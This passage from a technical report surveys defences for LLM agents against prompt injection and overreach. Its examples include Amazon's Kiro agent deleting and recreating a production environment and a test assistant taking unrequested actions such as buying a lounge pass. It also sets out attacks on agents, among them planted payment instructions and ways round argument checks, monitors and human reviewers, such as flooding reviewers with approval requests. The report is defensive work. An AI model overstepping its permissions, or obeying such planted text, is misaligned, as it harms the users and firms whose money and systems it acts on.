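P(two reviewers both miss) = average of q² = p² + variance of q

The variance is zero only if every request is equally hard. At the other extreme, one request in ten might fool every reviewer while the rest fool no one. Each reviewer would then miss the same 10% of requests, and so would any number of reviewers together. A second reviewer helps with such requests only if that reviewer has information or skills the first one lacks.

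### Agents that approve one another

Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, found that 15 of 21 agent products ask people to approve individual actions. Having a second agent review those actions is much cheaper and avoids fatigue, but the second agent may fail on the same requests that fooled the first. Wang and colleagues point out that text that can manipulate an agent can potentially manipulate a model that judges the agent.

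Two agents built on the same model are likely to misread the same sentence in the same way. Models from different companies may still make the same error if they rely on the same evidence. In the Agent Step-Up test with the hidden recipient, fifteen approvals were no better than one because all the models relied on the same false description.

Anthropic's automated check avoids part of this problem because the model that judges each action doesn't see the agent's own words or the results of its tools. A planted web page can still mislead the agent, but the judging model never reads the page.

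In Anthropic's experiment, the automated check failed to block 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and the testers refused only six of those 116. Requiring approval from both the check and a tester would have reduced the number that got through from 116 to 110. If the testers' errors had been independent of the software's, they would have caught about 16. They probably caught fewer because the commands the software missed also looked less dangerous to people. But even with independent errors, about 100 would have got through, because the testers rarely refused anything.

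### The AWS Cost Explorer outage

In December 2025, an outage affected Cost Explorer, which Amazon Web Services (AWS) customers use to track their spending. The Financial Times reported, citing four people familiar with the matter, that a customer-facing system was interrupted for 13 hours after engineers let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes and it chose to "delete and recreate the environment". According to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, the newspaper also reported that AWS gave its AI tools the same permissions as the engineers using them, and that the engineers did not need the second person's approval that AWS normally requires.

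Amazon blamed user error, specifically a misconfigured role, and said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual action. It described the event as extremely limited, affecting one service in one of its 39 geographic regions and leading to no customer inquiries. A spokesperson told The Stack that an engineer had been using a role with "broader permissions than expected", and that Kiro by default requests authorisation before it acts. The Financial Times had reported a second outage involving another Amazon AI tool, but Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false".

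The two accounts of the December outage can both be right, because an overly broad role made the change possible and the lack of a second approval meant no colleague had a chance to question it. Amazon addressed the missing approval by making peer review mandatory for production access. The Stack notes that Amazon did not specify who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers access by an agent.

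Neither account shows that a colleague would have stopped the deletion. The colleague would have had to understand what Kiro was about to delete, and a short description of the change might not have made that clear. A narrower role would have blocked the deletion without relying on anyone's judgement, as a narrower token would have done for PocketOS.

A person can also repeat an agent's mistake. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) covers separate outages on Amazon's shopping site in March 2026. Amazon said that only one of the incidents involved AI tools, and that it happened because an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an agent had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. The engineer could have caught the error by checking the advice against a current source. Amazon denied introducing new approval requirements for engineers who use AI tools.

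### Three signers and one false screen

In the largest known failure of k-of-n approval, which involved no AI agent, thieves took more than $1.4 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit on 21 February 2025. The money was in a cold wallet, whose keys stay offline, and every transfer needed approval from at least three signers (Rivas, Santos and Sanz, 2025, *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack*).

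The signers all used software from the company Safe to review and approve transfers. In an interim report released by Bybit, the security firm Sygnia found that the attackers appeared to have compromised a Safe developer's machine and used it to alter that software, according to The Block's *Lazarus appears to compromise Safe developer machine*. Wilson Center's *The Bybit Heist* describes how, when Bybit's staff went to approve a routine transfer, their screens showed an apparently legitimate transaction with the intended destination. The transaction they signed instead gave the attackers control of the wallet.

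If three signers each independently missed one false transaction in ten, all three would miss the same one only once in a thousand. But the signers at Bybit relied on the same display, so the attackers had to falsify only one source of information. The signatures were valid and came from the right people, so the wallet accepted them. Requiring five signers would also have failed if all five had relied on that display.

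The signers could have verified the transaction's full details on the hardware device that held the signing key, but they approved it without doing so, according to Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft*. One signer might have stopped the theft by checking the destination on that device or in software from another supplier.

A company makes the same mistake if all the approvers for its agents read the request from one gateway, because anyone who controls that gateway can deceive them all, even if each approver signs on a separate phone. At least one approver should check the important details elsewhere, for example by phoning a supplier, on a number the company already had, to confirm its new bank account.

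## Where are these controls hard to apply?

Each of these controls compares an agent's action with a rule, a label, a public key or the details a person approved, all settled beforehand. This suits routine jobs. In other kinds of work, nobody can settle one of these in advance, so the control blocks useful actions or lets harmful ones through.

### Tasks that change along the way

Suppose a user asks an agent to buy a desk lamp. At checkout, the shop requires a login and emails the user a one-time code. The agent has to read the user's email to get the code, which a policy written from the request "buy a desk lamp" would probably not allow.

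*AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 60 tasks, all of which require the agent to change its plan as it works. Each task depends on at least one genuine instruction from a third party, such as an instruction to log in on a checkout page, and the tasks take 7.1 steps on average. In the AgentDojo benchmark, only 6 of the 97 tasks require a change of plan, so a defence can score well by holding the agent to its first plan.

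The researchers tested four defences that restrict an agent's tools or calls. Two were CaMeL and Progent, discussed earlier. The third, Tool Filter, has a model choose the necessary tools before the agent starts. The fourth, DRIFT, has one model plan the calls and another judge any departure from the plan.

| Defence | Tasks completed, GPT-4o | Tasks completed, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Attack success, GPT-4o | Attack success, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
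|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 51.7% | 37.8% | 20.6% |
| Tool Filter | 8.3% | 1.7% | 4.2% | 0% |
| CaMeL | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Progent | 6.7% | 25.0% | 1.7% | 1.6% |
| DRIFT | 30.0% | 36.7% | 0.8% | 1.1% |

CaMeL's perfect security means little here, because it completed no tasks. Tool Filter removed tools that looked unnecessary at the start but turned out to be essential. Progent's policies were less accurate when there were more tools to choose from, and the errors built up over long tasks until the policy blocked almost every useful tool. DRIFT kept the most utility because its second model can approve a change of plan, but its protection depends on that model's judgement.

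The comparison is somewhat harsh. CaMeL and Progent handle difficult cases by asking for confirmation, but the researchers told the agents not to ask because they often stopped to do so. The models were also old. However, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) got similar results in *Evolution Under Fire* when they reran the comparison with a newer open model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. It completed 41 of the 60 tasks without a defence, none with CaMeL and four with Progent.

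Wang and colleagues then had GPT-5 write and repeatedly revise the whole program around an agent, keeping only versions that preserved utility. Between rounds, they searched for new attacks on the best versions. With GPT-4o-mini, the selected program completed 28 tasks, one more than the undefended agent, and cut attack success from 50.4% to 3.0%. Without further changes, the same program completed 39 tasks with the Qwen model and cut attack success from 32.1% to 0.9%. These are the best results here, but the search also used AgentDyn to choose among programs, so the results may not carry over to new tasks. The program can also consult other models, and there is no proof of what it will block.

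Rules that state general conditions work better for changing tasks than rules that follow a plan. Under ActGov, by Zhang and colleagues, an agent can change its plan freely, but each call has to satisfy three sets of rules: which tools the task may use, which actions are always prohibited, and which conditions, such as a user's approval, must be met first. This probably helps explain why the agent kept most of its utility on AgentDyn in ActGov's own tests.

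### Tasks that hand authority to a document

*Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents* (2025) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to find a program's installation guide and follow it. The guide's author then directs the agent with the user's permission, so a malicious guide doesn't have to override the user's request. Coding agents routinely follow such guides. *You Told Me to Do It* (2026) points out that developers design these agents to follow a project's documentation. In its simulations, models from four families all complied with instructions planted in the documentation.

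Garby and colleagues ran into the same problem with Randori, an agent they wrote in their own programming language. Randori's planning model can mark certain data as trusted in the program it writes before reading anything untrusted. With GPT-5.2 and all label checks on, Randori completed 75% of AgentDojo's banking tasks, twice CaMeL's share. Attacks succeeded in only two of 1,296 attacked runs, both in the same case, where the user had asked the agent to read a file and make the payment it described, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents.

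The attack failed when the researchers removed Randori's ability to declare data trusted. But this also made some ordinary tasks impossible, because they too required the agent to act on a file. With the model MiMo-v2.5, the share of completed tasks fell from 64.6% to 54.2%.

CaMeL's developers had found the same payment case, one of two attacks that succeeded against their system, and they class it as outside what CaMeL protects against. In the other, the agent quoted a hotel review in its answer. That case also remained unsolved in FIDES and in Tacit, which tracks an agent's permissions through a programming language's types. Garby and colleagues conclude that the two cases mark a limit of tracking where data goes, since four independently built systems left one or both unsolved.

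A plan fixed in advance doesn't always help with such requests either. Garby and colleagues ran CaMeL without its policy checks, and one user request was to follow a file's instructions precisely. The planning model never read the file, but it wrote a program with a branch for every tool, so the file's author could choose any of them.

Many instructions in outside text are genuine, so ignoring them all is not a solution. In the AgentDyn tests, one filter, ProtectAI, could not distinguish helpful instructions from harmful ones, and GPT-4o completed no tasks with it.

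Users can leave fewer details to untrusted text. Agent-Sentry notes that benchmark prompts such as "read 'payments.txt' and pay the bill" leave the account, amount and reference to the file, and it expects real users to state at least one of these themselves. If the user types the account number and leaves only the amount to the file, a false file can change the amount but not the recipient, and a cap can limit the amount.

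*Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a policy gate from Google for tasks that require an agent to follow instructions in a text it reads. The gate limits the agent to the instructions in one document. If a user asks an agent to complete the items on a to-do list, the gate's first policy leaves the permissions for those items unspecified. The gate adds them only after the agent has fetched the list, so the agent never has permission to do whatever a list might contain. Someone who can edit the list could presumably still add an item. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) calls tasks in which untrusted text has to determine an action the field's deepest open problem, because no theory yet explains which of these tasks can be secured.

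### False statements in permitted messages

Suppose a manager asks an agent to summarise three suppliers' bids. One bid contains a false claim about a rival's safety record, and the summary repeats it. The agent has read only the files it was meant to read and written only to the manager, but the manager may still choose the wrong supplier because of the false claim.

A gate can check a message's recipient, length and attachments, but ordinary code cannot tell whether a summary is fair. *Adaptive Evaluation* warns that this gap will matter more as people act on more text from agents. Agent-Sentry does not cover misleading summaries or phishing links in an agent's answers. Its paper also acknowledges that it will not reliably stop a payment based on a false invoice that looks just like a real one.

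Sapien offers a partial remedy. When ordinary code cannot check a property, a Sapien policy can use a separate model to answer a narrow yes-or-no question, such as whether an email faithfully summarises a particular document. The narrow question limits what the answer can affect, but the model still has to read text that an attacker may have written. Tiffany and colleagues call this protection best-effort. The model also checks the summary only against the document, so a faithful summary of a false bid would pass.

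Operators can avoid relying on the model for some of the facts. Ordinary code can copy prices and account numbers from the company's records into a message and attach the original bid so that the manager sees who made the claim. The manager still has to judge whether the claim is true.

### Shells and other general-purpose tools

Permission checks are hard to apply to a shell because it can run any program on the computer. Permission to use a payment tool covers only payments, but permission to use a shell covers reading, changing, deleting or sending nearly anything the agent's account can reach. Refusing the shell makes the agent much less useful, but if the operator allows it, the fact that a call is permitted is little evidence that the call is safe.

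Jing's tests showed that a sandbox handles shell commands better than a gate does, but a sandbox also blocks useful work. In the main tests by Singh and Srinivasa, a sandbox with no network access prevented all measured harm, but the agent completed only 6 of 8 harmless runs in one set and 12 of 24 in another. Every failed run involved a legitimate upload that the sandbox blocked. When a separate program delivered approved requests for the agent, the uploads worked again, but so did attacks that added a secret to an approved upload.

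An operating system can also limit everything that a command starts. In *ActPlane* (2026), a set of rules covers a process and all the processes it launches. A child process can add restrictions but cannot remove any that it inherits, as with a macaroon's caveats, so the original rules still apply to a new program that planted text gets the agent to launch. The kernel, the core of the operating system, checks changes to the rules.

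The operator still has to decide which files and connections each job needs, and a coding agent may need a great many. A shell is safest when it runs on a copy of the project with no live credentials and the agent uses structured requests for anything that affects the real system.

### Agents that operate screens

Permission checks are hard to apply to agents that use software as a person does, by looking at the screen, moving a pointer and typing. These agents can work with programs that have no interface for agents, but a tool call may contain only "click at 412, 630". That click could close a window or confirm a payment, depending on what is on the screen, and a permission check that receives only the coordinates cannot distinguish between them.

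Screenshots are also hard to label as trusted or untrusted, because one image can contain a bank's own buttons beside an advertiser's text. The planning model needs to see the screen to choose where to click, but if it sees the whole image, it reads untrusted content.

Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, keep the planning model from seeing the screen. Before the agent starts, the planning model writes a program that covers the situations it expects. At each point, a second model describes the screen. A separate model call compares that description with a condition in the program, such as whether the login page is open, and returns yes or no. The interpreter then follows the matching branch.

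These programs are much longer than CaMeL's usual ones because the planning model has to predict what the screen may show. They average 213 lines and 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and four branches for AgentDojo's tasks. About half of each program is fallback code that a given run never reaches.

The researchers tested the design on 109 tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary desktop and browser tasks, that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had solved without protection. When the planning model could not see the screen, the agent solved 31 of them (28%) on the first attempt and 62 (57%) in at least one of five attempts. Relying on the second figure means assuming that someone can tell which attempt succeeded and that the failed ones did no harm, which is a strong assumption for an agent with access to a real bank account. The design used 1.88 times as many tokens as an undefended agent. A version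 based on FIDES used 29.6 times as many, because it sent the full history back to the planning model at every step.

False content on the screen can still make the second model misreport what is there, and the program then follows a branch written for another situation. In the tests, content in an advertisement could send the agent to a different website. The researchers tried comparing the screen with the page's underlying code and asking another vision model to confirm what was there, but attacks got past both checks. All of the agent's information about the screen came from sources the attacker could influence.

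*Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (Seip, Markovinović and Hein, 2026) describes SA-CUA, a system that hides the whole screen from the planning model and then reveals only the regions it classes as trusted. It uses the accessibility tree, a structured description of the screen that programs provide for aids such as screen readers. A model drafts the rules for each type of page from this structure with all the text removed, so nothing written on the page can influence the draft. A later check does read the text, but it can only change a region from trusted to untrusted. In the researchers' tests, SA-CUA left no untrusted free text visible, while an earlier system that had a model pick out the untrusted parts left 44.1% of it visible.

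SA-CUA blocks clicks in untrusted regions, but it can still use a value from such a region if a trusted source confirms it. For example, the user may want a software package that prints coloured text, and a forum post names a package. A component that has not seen the post first lists the names it would expect, and ordinary code then checks whether the post's name matches one of them. A false post can make the check fail, but it cannot get a name chosen by the attacker accepted. On one benchmark, with Qwen3.8-27B, SA-CUA completed 86.2% of tasks, compared with 18.5% for a CaMeL-based agent. No attack succeeded against SA-CUA.

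This approach works only if a trusted source has the answer. Seip and colleagues also rely on the user to list trusted websites and contacts, and they exclude attacks that take over a trusted site. SA-CUA reveals some items, such as prices and dates, because they are too short to contain an instruction, but a false price could still lead the agent to make a bad purchase.

### Harmless steps that add up to harm

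An agent may be allowed to read a confidential report and to email a customer, but doing both can leak the report. A permission check that evaluates each action separately can prevent this only by forbidding one of them, which would stop legitimate work.

Sapien's policies therefore describe permitted sequences of calls. Suppose a user asks an agent to refund the person who sent money last week. A list of permitted tools would have to include the payment tool, and the agent could then send any amount to anyone. A Sapien policy can instead require:

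list_transactions, then send_money(recipient, amount), where a payment from last week has that sender and that amount

The gate tracks the agent's progress and what each tool returned. It blocks payments until the agent has listed the transactions, then checks each payment's recipient and amount against those transactions.

To test security, Tiffany and colleagues assumed that the attacker controlled the agent completely, then checked whether a policy allowed any sequence of calls that would achieve the attacker's goal. This is a harder test than replaying known attacks. The policies ruled out 93% to 95% of attacks on AgentDojo, but only 62% to 85% on Toolathlon, a benchmark of longer tasks. That was still about twice as many as a list of permitted tools ruled out. Utility stayed within a few percentage points of an unrestricted agent's.

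In *OpenAgentFlow* (2026), a shared controller keeps the history of several agents and devices. It blocked 96.1% of the attacks in a set of 200 cases and wrongly blocked 6.4% of the harmless actions. The history helped most when nothing in the current action looked wrong.

Checking an agent's earlier actions helps only if the record includes the relevant steps. Each Sapien policy covers a single task, so an agent might copy a confidential figure into a note during one task and send the note to a customer during the next without breaking either policy. A label stored with the note would help. People also have to recognise a dangerous combination of tools before they can forbid it, and 30 tools give 870 ordered pairs of different tools, not counting longer sequences.

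### Senders without keys

Signatures are hard to apply to text from outsiders. The finance director can sign an instruction because the company gave her a signing key and recorded the matching public key, but customers who open tickets, suppliers who email invoices and strangers who edit web pages usually have no key that the agent's operator knows. The agent's job still requires it to read what they write.

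Many mail servers already sign outgoing messages on behalf of a domain, such as example.com, under a standard called DKIM. The recipient's server checks the signature with that domain's public key. A valid signature shows that the domain took responsibility for the message and that the signed parts have not changed. It does not identify the employee who wrote the message or show that the employee is authorized to change bank account details. A thief who takes over a supplier's mailbox gets valid signatures, and so does a fraudster who registers a lookalike domain. A free mail service signs messages for all its users. Website encryption has a similar limit, because it does not identify the author of a comment on the site.

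Software cannot tell from a text's wording alone whether the user authorised what it asks for. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (2026) tested Prompt Guard, a detector from Meta, on 8,400 emails, some of which claimed an authorisation the user had never given. The detector scored 0.43 on a scale where 1 is perfect separation and 0.5 is no better than guessing. The emails contained none of the usual phrases of an attack. To recognise the false claims, the detector would have needed to know what the user had authorised, which was not in the emails.

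A company can set up signing keys with the few outsiders who could cause the largest losses, such as its main suppliers. It can treat messages from everyone else as requests and use its own records to decide what is authorized. For example, an invoice might prompt a payment, but only to the account already on file. A person would still need to check new suppliers and changed accounts.

These controls are also hard to apply when agents write to other companies' agents. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, lists identity standards for agents among the infrastructure that is still missing.

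### Writing and maintaining the rules

A bank can pay specialists to write policies, but most people with a personal AI assistant will have to write their own or accept someone else's. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested how well they manage. In the study, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an assistant through a simulated day. Eleven of the 18 actions it attempted served the day's stated goals. The other seven went beyond them, such as buying an airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

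One group decided on every action, and another decided only on the actions a model referred to them. The third group set rules beforehand, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information.

| | Decided every action | Model reviewed first | Wrote own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 34 | 44 | 35 |
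| Overreaching actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Approval rate when asked about overreach | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Requests per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Total time per person | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

The people who wrote rules had the least protection. After adjustment, they blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than those who decided every action (95% interval 8.1 to 32.1). The difference between the rule writers and the group with a model reviewer was not statistically reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

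Most of the rules left the decision for later. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. Of the 245 overreaching actions in this group, the "never" rules blocked 31 and the "allow" rules let 15 through. Participants were asked about the other 199 and approved 133. The study doesn't establish why they approved more than the other groups did.

Choosing "ask" was often reasonable because the categories were too broad for a firm answer. "Never spend money" would have blocked the lounge pass, but also the necessary ride to the airport. Rules with a spending cap or a list of payees could block the pass and allow the ride, but they take longer to write and require people to know in advance what the day will involve.

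The results need some caution. The extra actions came from the assistant, not from an attacker, and participants risked none of their own money or data. Yan recruited some of the rule-writers after random assignment had ended. Participants may also have welcomed some of the extra actions, since 30 of the 34 who decided on every action approved an unrequested phone call to the airport.

Rules about consequences also require someone to decide what consequences each tool has. Yan's prototype uses a model to sort tools by their descriptions. In a simulation where a user had forbidden one category, it failed to block 14% of the tools in that category and wrongly blocked 4% of the tools outside it. When the model classified the ten hardest tools again, it changed its labels for what five of them do. Every new or changed tool must also be classified.

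Having a model write the rules saves effort, but the rules may permit too much. *Ajar* (2026) measures the access that such rules allow beyond what a task needs. When the researchers stopped Progent from updating its first policy, this excess grew by more than half with Claude Sonnet 5 and by about a quarter with Claude Haiku 4.5. The looser policies allowed hardly any more of the access the agent needed. Updating is therefore worthwhile despite the risk that planted text will loosen the rules, which *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) also points out. Progent limits that risk by requiring approval for wider policies, but this takes up a person's attention.

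*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends keeping rules as code, recording each version and testing every change before it takes effect. Open Policy Agent, a widely used program for this, can check requests from any system against such rules. Existing company policies often need extending first, because they describe the person, the device and the data but have no field for the action an agent is trying to take. Operators can turn each mistake they find into a test that later versions have to pass. The tests still miss cases nobody has thought of, such as the legitimate cancellations that one of the model-written airline policies blocked.

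## What does each control add when they are combined?

Suppose the firm with the invoice agent adopts most of these controls at once. The agent reads supplier email, matches each invoice to a purchase order and drafts the payment. The firm plans for the worst case, in which the agent obeys any instruction in an email.

### An agent that pays invoices

The agent's database account can read suppliers, orders and invoices, and it can add draft payments. It cannot edit a supplier's bank details, and the agent has no credential for the bank. A policy gate on another machine checks each draft and sends the ones it allows to the bank:

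```yaml
tool: draft_payment
rules:                      # the first rule that matches decides
  - deny:     supplier != supplier_on(order)
  - deny:     account != account_on_file(supplier)
  - deny:     amount > unpaid_balance(order)
  - escalate: amount > 10000        # a second person must approve
  - allow:    everything else
on_error: deny
```

Changing a supplier's bank details requires a separate procedure. A supplier that has registered a public key with the firm can send a signed request, which ordinary code verifies. For any other supplier, a clerk phones the number the firm already had and asks whether the change is real. The agent can pass a request on to the clerk but cannot make the change itself.

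For payments above $10,000, someone in finance who did not place the order must approve the exact payment on a screen generated by trusted code. The gate then repeats its checks just before sending the payment. *Authorization you build*, a UT Austin lecture on approvals for unattended software, recommends this step because the facts may have changed since the approval. For example, two invoices for the same order might both be waiting, and paying one could use up the balance.

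The lecture sorts actions by their consequences and by how reversible they are. Reading needs no approval, a consequential action outside the system needs a person to approve its exact details, and a destructive or irreversible one needs two people or an emergency procedure. By that standard, a person should approve even the firm's small payments. The firm allows them without approval because its staff would otherwise face hundreds of routine requests, and people who answer many requests tend to stop reading them.

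### Three attacks on the invoice agent

The firm has ordered 40 chairs from Northgate Supplies for $4,800, and Northgate's account on file is 41-7730.

An email says that Northgate has moved to a new bank, and the agent treats this as true. If the agent drafts a payment to the new account, the gate denies it because the account number differs from the one on file. If the agent tries to edit the file, the database rejects the edit. If it passes on a request to change the details, the clerk phones Northgate and learns that nothing has changed.

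These controls depend on one another. The gate compares the payment with the supplier's record, so its check is reliable only if that record is protected. If the agent could edit the record, it could enter the fraudster's number first, and the payment would then match. The same would happen if the clerk accepted the change by email.

**An inflated amount.** An invoice lists $9,400 for the chairs. The gate denies the payment, even if no one notices anything odd, because only $4,800 remains unpaid on the order. Splitting the sum over several invoices does not help the attacker, because each payment reduces the unpaid balance.

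This check catches an overcharge only if the bill exceeds what the order allows. If the firm has an open order for $60,000 of maintenance over a year, the contractor can overcharge by several thousand dollars and stay within the balance. A bill above $10,000 goes to a second person, who can catch the overcharge only by finding out how much work the contractor did.

Northgate sends a $4,800 invoice for the chairs, which it has not delivered. The supplier, account and amount all match an open order, and the amount is too small to need a second approval, so the firm pays. A signature would not stop this, since Northgate could sign the invoice itself. A better model might not either, because the invoice looks exactly like an honest one.

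An outsider would gain little by sending the false invoice, because the money goes to Northgate's own account. The controls therefore limit the people who can easily profit to the firm's own suppliers, and limit the possible loss to the unpaid balance of open orders. Any such loss is in-policy harm, which the firm can reduce only by having the gate check another fact.

Accountants have long used such a fact in the three-way match, where a company pays only if the invoice, the order and a record of delivery all agree. If warehouse staff record deliveries in a table that the agent cannot edit, the gate can hold Northgate's payment until the chairs arrive. The match is harder for services such as consulting, because there are no goods to receive. An employee has to vouch for the work instead, and that employee may be careless or colluding with the consultant.

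Removing one control at a time shows what each contributes:

| Control the firm leaves out | What an attacker could then do |
|---|---|
| Limits on the agent's database account | Have the agent change the bank details, so that the gate accepts the new account |
| The gate's checks on payee and amount | Get payments of up to $10,000 sent to any account without a person seeing them |
| The signed request or phone call | Change the bank details by convincing a clerk with an email |
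| The second person | Collect a large open order with one false invoice that nobody reviews |

After paying, the firm should compare its bank statements with its orders and deliveries. The UT Austin lecture recommends keeping a record of every action's effect and checking it against what actually happened, because an agent's own report is not evidence. This check would find Northgate's false invoice, but only after the firm had paid it.

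### Four gates and 33 attack variants

The invoice example is invented, but Aljumaily and colleagues compared similar layers in a test with working code. They wrote 13 tasks and 12 tools for an agent, including tools for sending email, deleting files and changing industrial equipment settings. Each attack either added a tool call or rewrote one the agent was about to make. Separate code checked whether an unauthorised action had taken effect, without relying on any of the defences.

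The researchers built four gates of increasing strength:

- a list of permitted tools
- basic checks on the arguments of each call
- stricter checks, which also handle unusual ways of writing an address or a file path
- a task-bound gate, which permits only the calls that the user's task requires and stops confidential data from leaving

In one comparison, which used no language model, the researchers gave each gate 33 attack variants that would have done harm without a gate and counted how many it let through. In a second comparison, two small open models, the 1.5-billion-parameter and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5, acted as the agent and read the planted text. The researchers tested each model with 156 attacks per gate.

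| Gate | Variants admitted, of 33 | Attacks carried out, 1.5B model | Attacks carried out, 7B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33 | 66% | 86% |
| List of permitted tools | 27 | 42% | 67% |
| Basic argument checks | 18 | 10% | 21% |
| Stricter argument checks | 6 | 9% | 22% |
| Task-bound gate | 1 | 1.3% | 7.7% |

Behind the task-bound gate, the models still proposed the attacker's action in 64% and 84% of episodes.

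The stricter checks admitted a third as many variants as the basic ones but did no better with the real models. The models mostly wrote their arguments in the ordinary way, so the unusual forms that the stricter checks handle hardly came up. But in the researchers' simulation, an attacker who deliberately tried different forms, with up to 25 attempts, succeeded in 84.6% of campaigns against the basic checks and 30.8% against the stricter ones. An operator who tested only with ordinary attacks could easily conclude that the basic checks were good enough.

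The task-bound gate let through 2 attacks with the smaller model and 12 with the larger. All 14 came from one task, in which planted text gets the agent to put a false statement in a report it is allowed to write. Since 156 attacks across 13 tasks is 12 per task, the larger model apparently wrote the false statement every time. This is the same kind of harm as Northgate's false invoice, and the gate had no rule that could detect either.

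The gate's low rates are also partly due to the test's design. The gate permitted exactly the actions that the judging code counted as authorised, so its policy had no gaps. A firm's policy will have some, which the researchers simulated by removing rules at random while a fully compromised agent tried every attack. Average harm, on a scale from 0 to 10, rose from 0.69 with every rule in place to 1.62 when each rule had an 80% chance of being in place, and to 10 with no rules.

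The task-bound gate was useful even without an attacker. The smaller model made unauthorised calls in 40% of attack-free runs. Blocking those calls raised its completion rate from 50% to 71%, presumably because some of them would otherwise have made the task fail. The larger model made no unauthorised calls in these runs and completed 99% of its tasks with or without the gate.

### The detector that did better than expected

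The researchers also tested defences that work on the model's input: a warning in the prompt, marks on untrusted text, and a detector, which was the same model asked to classify the text as an attack or not. They built their simulation on the assumption that such defences weaken as an attacker keeps trying. In that simulation, a persistent attacker beat all of them 100% of the time.

They then used the success rates measured on the real models to calculate what ten independent attempts would achieve, for an attacker who picks the most effective type of attack:

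| Defence | 1.5B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| Warning in the prompt | 91% | 85% |
| Warning and marks on untrusted text | 84% | 60% |
| Marks and detector | 38% | 0% |
| Task-bound gate | 8% | 8% |

The warning alone did roughly as badly as the simulation predicted. The detector did better. Aljumaily and colleagues report that its result with the larger model contradicts their assumption. Since the attacks were fixed in advance, the result shows only that persistence alone does not always defeat a detector.

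Another measurement contradicted the simulation. The researchers had ranked six types of planted text by supposed strength and expected models to follow the stronger types more often. In a separate test, the smaller model followed one middling type half the time and a supposedly stronger one only 4% of the time. Defenders therefore can't assume that a model that resists the most forceful wording will also resist plainer wording.

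Combining the gate with the marks and detector reduced successful attacks to 0% with both models. The detector could keep the agent from writing the false report, which the gate would have allowed. With the larger model, this extra layer did not measurably reduce the share of tasks completed. With the smaller one, completed tasks fell from 71% with the gate alone to 44%, so using a weak model as the detector can greatly reduce how many tasks the agent completes. Adding a second control also helped in Jing's 313-case benchmark, where a sandbox beneath the gate stopped most of the attacks that the gate had missed.

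### Human review in the simulation

All of the study's results on human review come from simulation, with no real reviewers. The simulated reviewer catches a harmful request with a probability that falls as requests accumulate. Slightly simplified, it is:

P(reviewer catches it) = 0.9 × (1 − 0.3L) × 0.93ᵏ

Here L is the average number of approval requests in an ordinary task, and k is the number of earlier attempts by the attacker. If L is 0.6, as it was when the reviewer worked without a gate, the reviewer misses 26% of harmful requests at first and 64% after ten attempts. These rates result from the researchers' choices, so comparisons between arrangements are more informative than any single rate.

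Adding a reviewer for the most severe actions to the task-bound gate changed nothing, because the gate had already blocked every attack that would have reached the reviewer. The reviewer helped when the system also requested approval for less severe actions that followed untrusted text, such as writing a report after reading a stranger's email. The share of episodes in which a compromised agent succeeded fell from 23.1% to 8.7%, and average harm fell from 0.69 to 0.26. This required about 0.57 approval requests per ordinary task.

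For the same reason, the second approver at the invoice firm should spend their time on what the gate cannot check, such as whether the contractor did the maintenance.

With review but no gate, a compromised agent that kept asking for approval carried out a severe action in every episode. Even when the researchers removed the effects of fatigue and repetition, so that the reviewer missed harmful requests at a constant rate of one in ten, the agent succeeded in 92.6% of episodes, about the rate expected from 25 independent requests.

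The remedy they tested was a cap on approval requests. Ordinary code counts the requests in an episode and denies any beyond the limit without asking the reviewer. For review without a gate, the simulation gave these results:

| Cap on requests per episode | Severe action carried out | Average harm (0 to 10) | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17.3% | 2.25 | 95.4% |
| 2 | 37.4% | 4.40 | 99.4% |
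| 4 | 73.2% | 7.59 | 99.5% |
| 8 | 97.8% | 9.80 | 99.5% |
| None | 100% | 10.00 | 99.5% |

A cap of eight is almost useless here, and even a cap of one leaves a severe action in about one episode in six. With the task-bound gate in place as well, no severe action got through at any cap, and a cap of one cut average harm from 0.24 to 0.04. (The uncapped figure differs slightly from the 0.26 above because it comes from another run of the simulation.)

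How well a cap protects against fraud depends on what it counts. If the invoice firm allowed one request per email, a fraudster could get a new allowance by sending another email. A limit per supplier per week would be safer. A fraudster could then use up Northgate's allowance and delay a real payment, but that delay usually costs less than a stolen payment, and someone in finance can lift the block after a phone call.

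The simulation also gives a reason not to relax one layer because another seems to cover it. With the stricter argument checks as the gate, the researchers raised the severity threshold at which a person had to review every action, and relied on provenance labels to flag suspicious actions below that threshold. This reduced reviewers' work, but if the labels failed completely, the rate of severe actions was 7.7%, compared with 1.7% under the original threshold.

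### Would a robust model be enough?

Developers of the strongest models might object that all this effort addresses a problem they have nearly solved. In Gray Swan's test, attackers succeeded within 15 attempts only 2.0% of the time against Claude Opus 5, 2.6% against Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 2.8% against its Fable 5, according to The Decoder.

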